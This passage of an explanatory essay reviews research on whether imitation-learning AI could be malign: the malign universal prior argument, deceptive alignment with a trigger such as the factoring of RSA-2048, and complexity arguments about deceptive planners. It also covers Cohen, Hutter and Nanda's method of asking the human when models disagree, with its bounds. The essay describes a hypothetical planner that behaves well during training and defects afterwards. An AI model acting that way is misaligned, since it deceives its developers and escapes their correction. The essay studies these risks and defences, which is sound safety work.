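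If the beings gained control of that cell, they could choose what the program outputs. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the beings would broadcast a copy of some other world's data so that a predictor in that world came to rely on their program. Then, at a well-chosen moment, they would broadcast a mistake that led people there to build an AI serving the beings' interests. They could not know which world to copy, so they would pick at random among worlds where important decisions depend on such a predictor.

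Cohen and Hutter reply by comparing two explanations of the same records of human behaviour:

beings = (beings who sample important worlds) + (which world, and where in it)

direct = (important worlds) + (which world, and where in it)

Each term is the number of bits needed to describe what it names. The last term is the same in both, so it gives the beings no advantage. Christiano originally suggested that the bits needed to specify where the data come from left room for the beings to do better. Cohen and Hutter are right that the beings need those bits too.

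They also think the first term is smaller in the direct explanation, because that explanation leaves out the beings and their scheme. The scheme would demand a lot of the beings, who could never check whether it had worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe that something similar was producing our own experiences.

The claim about the first term is less certain. Simple physics may produce the beings without the program having to describe them, whereas "important world" could take many bits to define. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if the physics and the output location took 80 bits and the definition took 100, the beings would have about a million times as much weight as the definition. That advantage would disappear if only one such program in a million led to beings who carried out this scheme.

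Cohen and Christiano continued the debate in the comments on Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). Christiano called his original post "pretty unclear" and retold the argument as a story about a civilisation that comes to believe it exists inside such a predictor's imagination. He said the story was not particularly realistic.

Another objection, raised in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program could not use it to find worlds worth influencing. A commenter there replied that different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different efficiency, so the beings might understand the prior well enough without running it. Even if the commenter is right, no practical neural network searches through programs that simulate whole universes.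 According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks the malign prior argument is possibly, rather than probably, correct for the advanced AI systems that people will build.

### A planner that waits for training to end

The third argument applies to imitators the idea of deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It doesn't assume another universe. In this argument, a network contains a planner that has some aim and understands that training will change it if it predicts badly. The planner therefore predicts people accurately until training ends, and then pursues its aim.

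Such a planner would need some sign that training was over. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger mentions the factoring of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody could find its factors at the time. A planner could behave well until it saw the factors. Developers could not stage this event to test the planner, since they would need the factors themselves.

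Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* involve reinforcement learning, so applying the idea to imitators extends it by analogy. They report that Hubinger thinks the reasoning applies to any kind of training. They also stress that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen.

Their first substantive reply is that the planner must believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its answers affect how training changes it, and that its later answers will affect the world. Predicting records does not require any of these beliefs. A planner could treat each prediction as a small world that ends with the calculation, and it would predict just as well. The planner would also need to regard next week's altered network as itself, which is not a fact it could discover from the data.

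This reply is convincing for a network trained only on, say, chess positions, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about computers and how developers train models. Hubinger argues that access to internet text would let a model work out what stage of training or use it had reached. That makes the beliefs easier to acquire, but it doesn't explain why the planner would have goals beyond the current prediction.

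Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training should remove or degrade the planner. A deceptive network must contain a part that predicts people, and during training the planner only has to pass on that part's answer, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes", or reuse its share of the network to improve predictions. If the planner and the predicting part share settings, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to degrade, just as a network that has learned to recognise both images and music will gradually lose its ability to recognise music if developers continue to train it only on images.

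Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. Their reply also has a gap, because training adjusts a setting only when a small change to that setting would alter the penalty. Settings that matter only after the planner has seen the factors of RSA-2048 don't affect any training answer, so the prediction penalty doesn't change them. They would still shrink if developers also penalised large settings, as they often do. The reply is therefore strongest where the planner and the predictor share settings, or where training removes whatever the network doesn't use.

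### Which description is shorter

Hubinger gave a reason to expect deceptive planners in the same comments. He compared two planners that are built alike and differ only in their aims. If K is the length of the shortest description of something, then

K(honest planner) − K(deceptive planner) ≈ K(honest aim) − K(deceptive aim)

If training favours short descriptions, it favours a deceptive planner over an honest one, because an honest planner has to contain the full aim that its developers intended, which may be complicated. A deceptive planner can have almost any simple aim and work out for itself that behaving well in training will help it achieve that aim.

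Cohen argued the opposite for imitators. A deceptive model has to compute what the person would do, and also when to do something else. The part that computes what the person would do is itself an honest imitator, so an honest imitator should be simpler than a deceptive one.

A commenter replied that part of a program can have a longer description than the whole, as when a short program generates a much longer one and runs it. Similarly, a planner might work out how people behave from general principles, while an honest imitator would have to store the details. Cohen's argument would still hold if an honest imitator could use the same principles, and the commenter thought the difficult question was whether it could.

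### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a method that would catch an internal optimiser's chosen errors without looking inside the imitator. Earlier theory mostly assumed that an imitator could start again after a mistake. The imitator in this paper has only one run, during which it keeps learning from the demonstrator.

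The imitator gives each model of the person a weight and updates the weights whenever the person acts. It ranks the models by weight and takes a model seriously if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all models ranked above it)

With model weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the imitator keeps the first three models and ignores the fourth. Like the cautious imitator of the clerk's letters, it then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability.

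A planner hidden in one model therefore can't get a false letter past the true model. Trying only makes the imitator more likely to ask the clerk.

When the imitator asks, the person chooses the action. If θ is the probability of asking at some step, and the true model is among the serious ones, then counting both kinds of decision gives

P(action with the imitator) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(action with the person alone)

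If θ were at most 0.1 for 100 steps, no sequence of events could become more than 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. A disaster with a probability of one in a billion under the person's control could have a probability of at most one in 73,000. A disaster the person would never cause would remain impossible. This assumes the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind, without fixing θ in advance. As an event's probability under the person falls towards zero, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator does too, but much more slowly. They also bound the KL divergence in the direction that behaviour cloning does not control, where the average is taken over what the imitator does. This bound grows with the number of steps t as t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step tends to zero.

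### The cost of asking

These results are useful only if the imitator doesn't ask all the time. Let w be the true model's initial weight and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where the sum runs over all steps for ever. The true model always stays among the serious ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α must be well below w. With α = w/100, this probability is at least 99%, and the limit on the sum grows with the fourth power of 1/w. If w is one in a thousand and there are two possible actions, the limit is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. The imitator could ask at every step, once a second, for 1.5 trillion years without exceeding it.

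Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible. In their simulation, the imitator did far better than the worst case. It imitated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the employee an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. But one of the models exactly matched the simulated employee.

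The worst case is that each dishonest model makes its error at a different step, so the imitator has to ask once for each of them. Cohen considered this unrealistic at the start of learning, when each observation should rule out a large share of the wrong models. Later, only models that can predict the person well will remain, and the number of questions will depend on how much weight the dishonest ones have.

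Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a method for a simplified case with two actions and no randomness. If dishonest models have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, the number of questions is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If the dishonest models have a thousand times the true model's weight, the imitator needs to ask roughly a thousand questions, which a company could manage. One commenter thought that in a model a trillion bits long, the honest version might easily need 100 bits more than a dishonest one. The ratio would then be 2¹⁰⁰, and the imitator would need about 10³⁰ questions. Cohen estimated that the dishonest version would be longer. Whether the method is practical therefore also depends on which version is shorter.

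### When no model is exactly right

All these guarantees assume realisability, which means that the models considered include the true description of the person. Cohen and colleagues write that this assumption is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope that if the closest model rarely causes a certain kind of disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this.

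The clumsy honest predictor loses 0.001 nats per observed action, while the dishonest one loses a millionth of a nat. If they start with equal weight and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the value in the travel agency simulation, the imitator will stop considering the honest model after about 32,000 observed actions. If no other honest model remains, no honest prediction will contradict the dishonest model when it makes its error. A smaller α would delay this, but it would also make the imitator ask more often. Developers would have to choose α without knowing how much weight the true model has, or whether the imitator's set of models includes it.

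Neural networks add another difficulty, because ordinary training produces one network rather than a weighted list of every plausible model. Kosoy also suggested that several separately trained networks could replace the list. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that this tendency probably increases with size, so they might all contain the same planted error.
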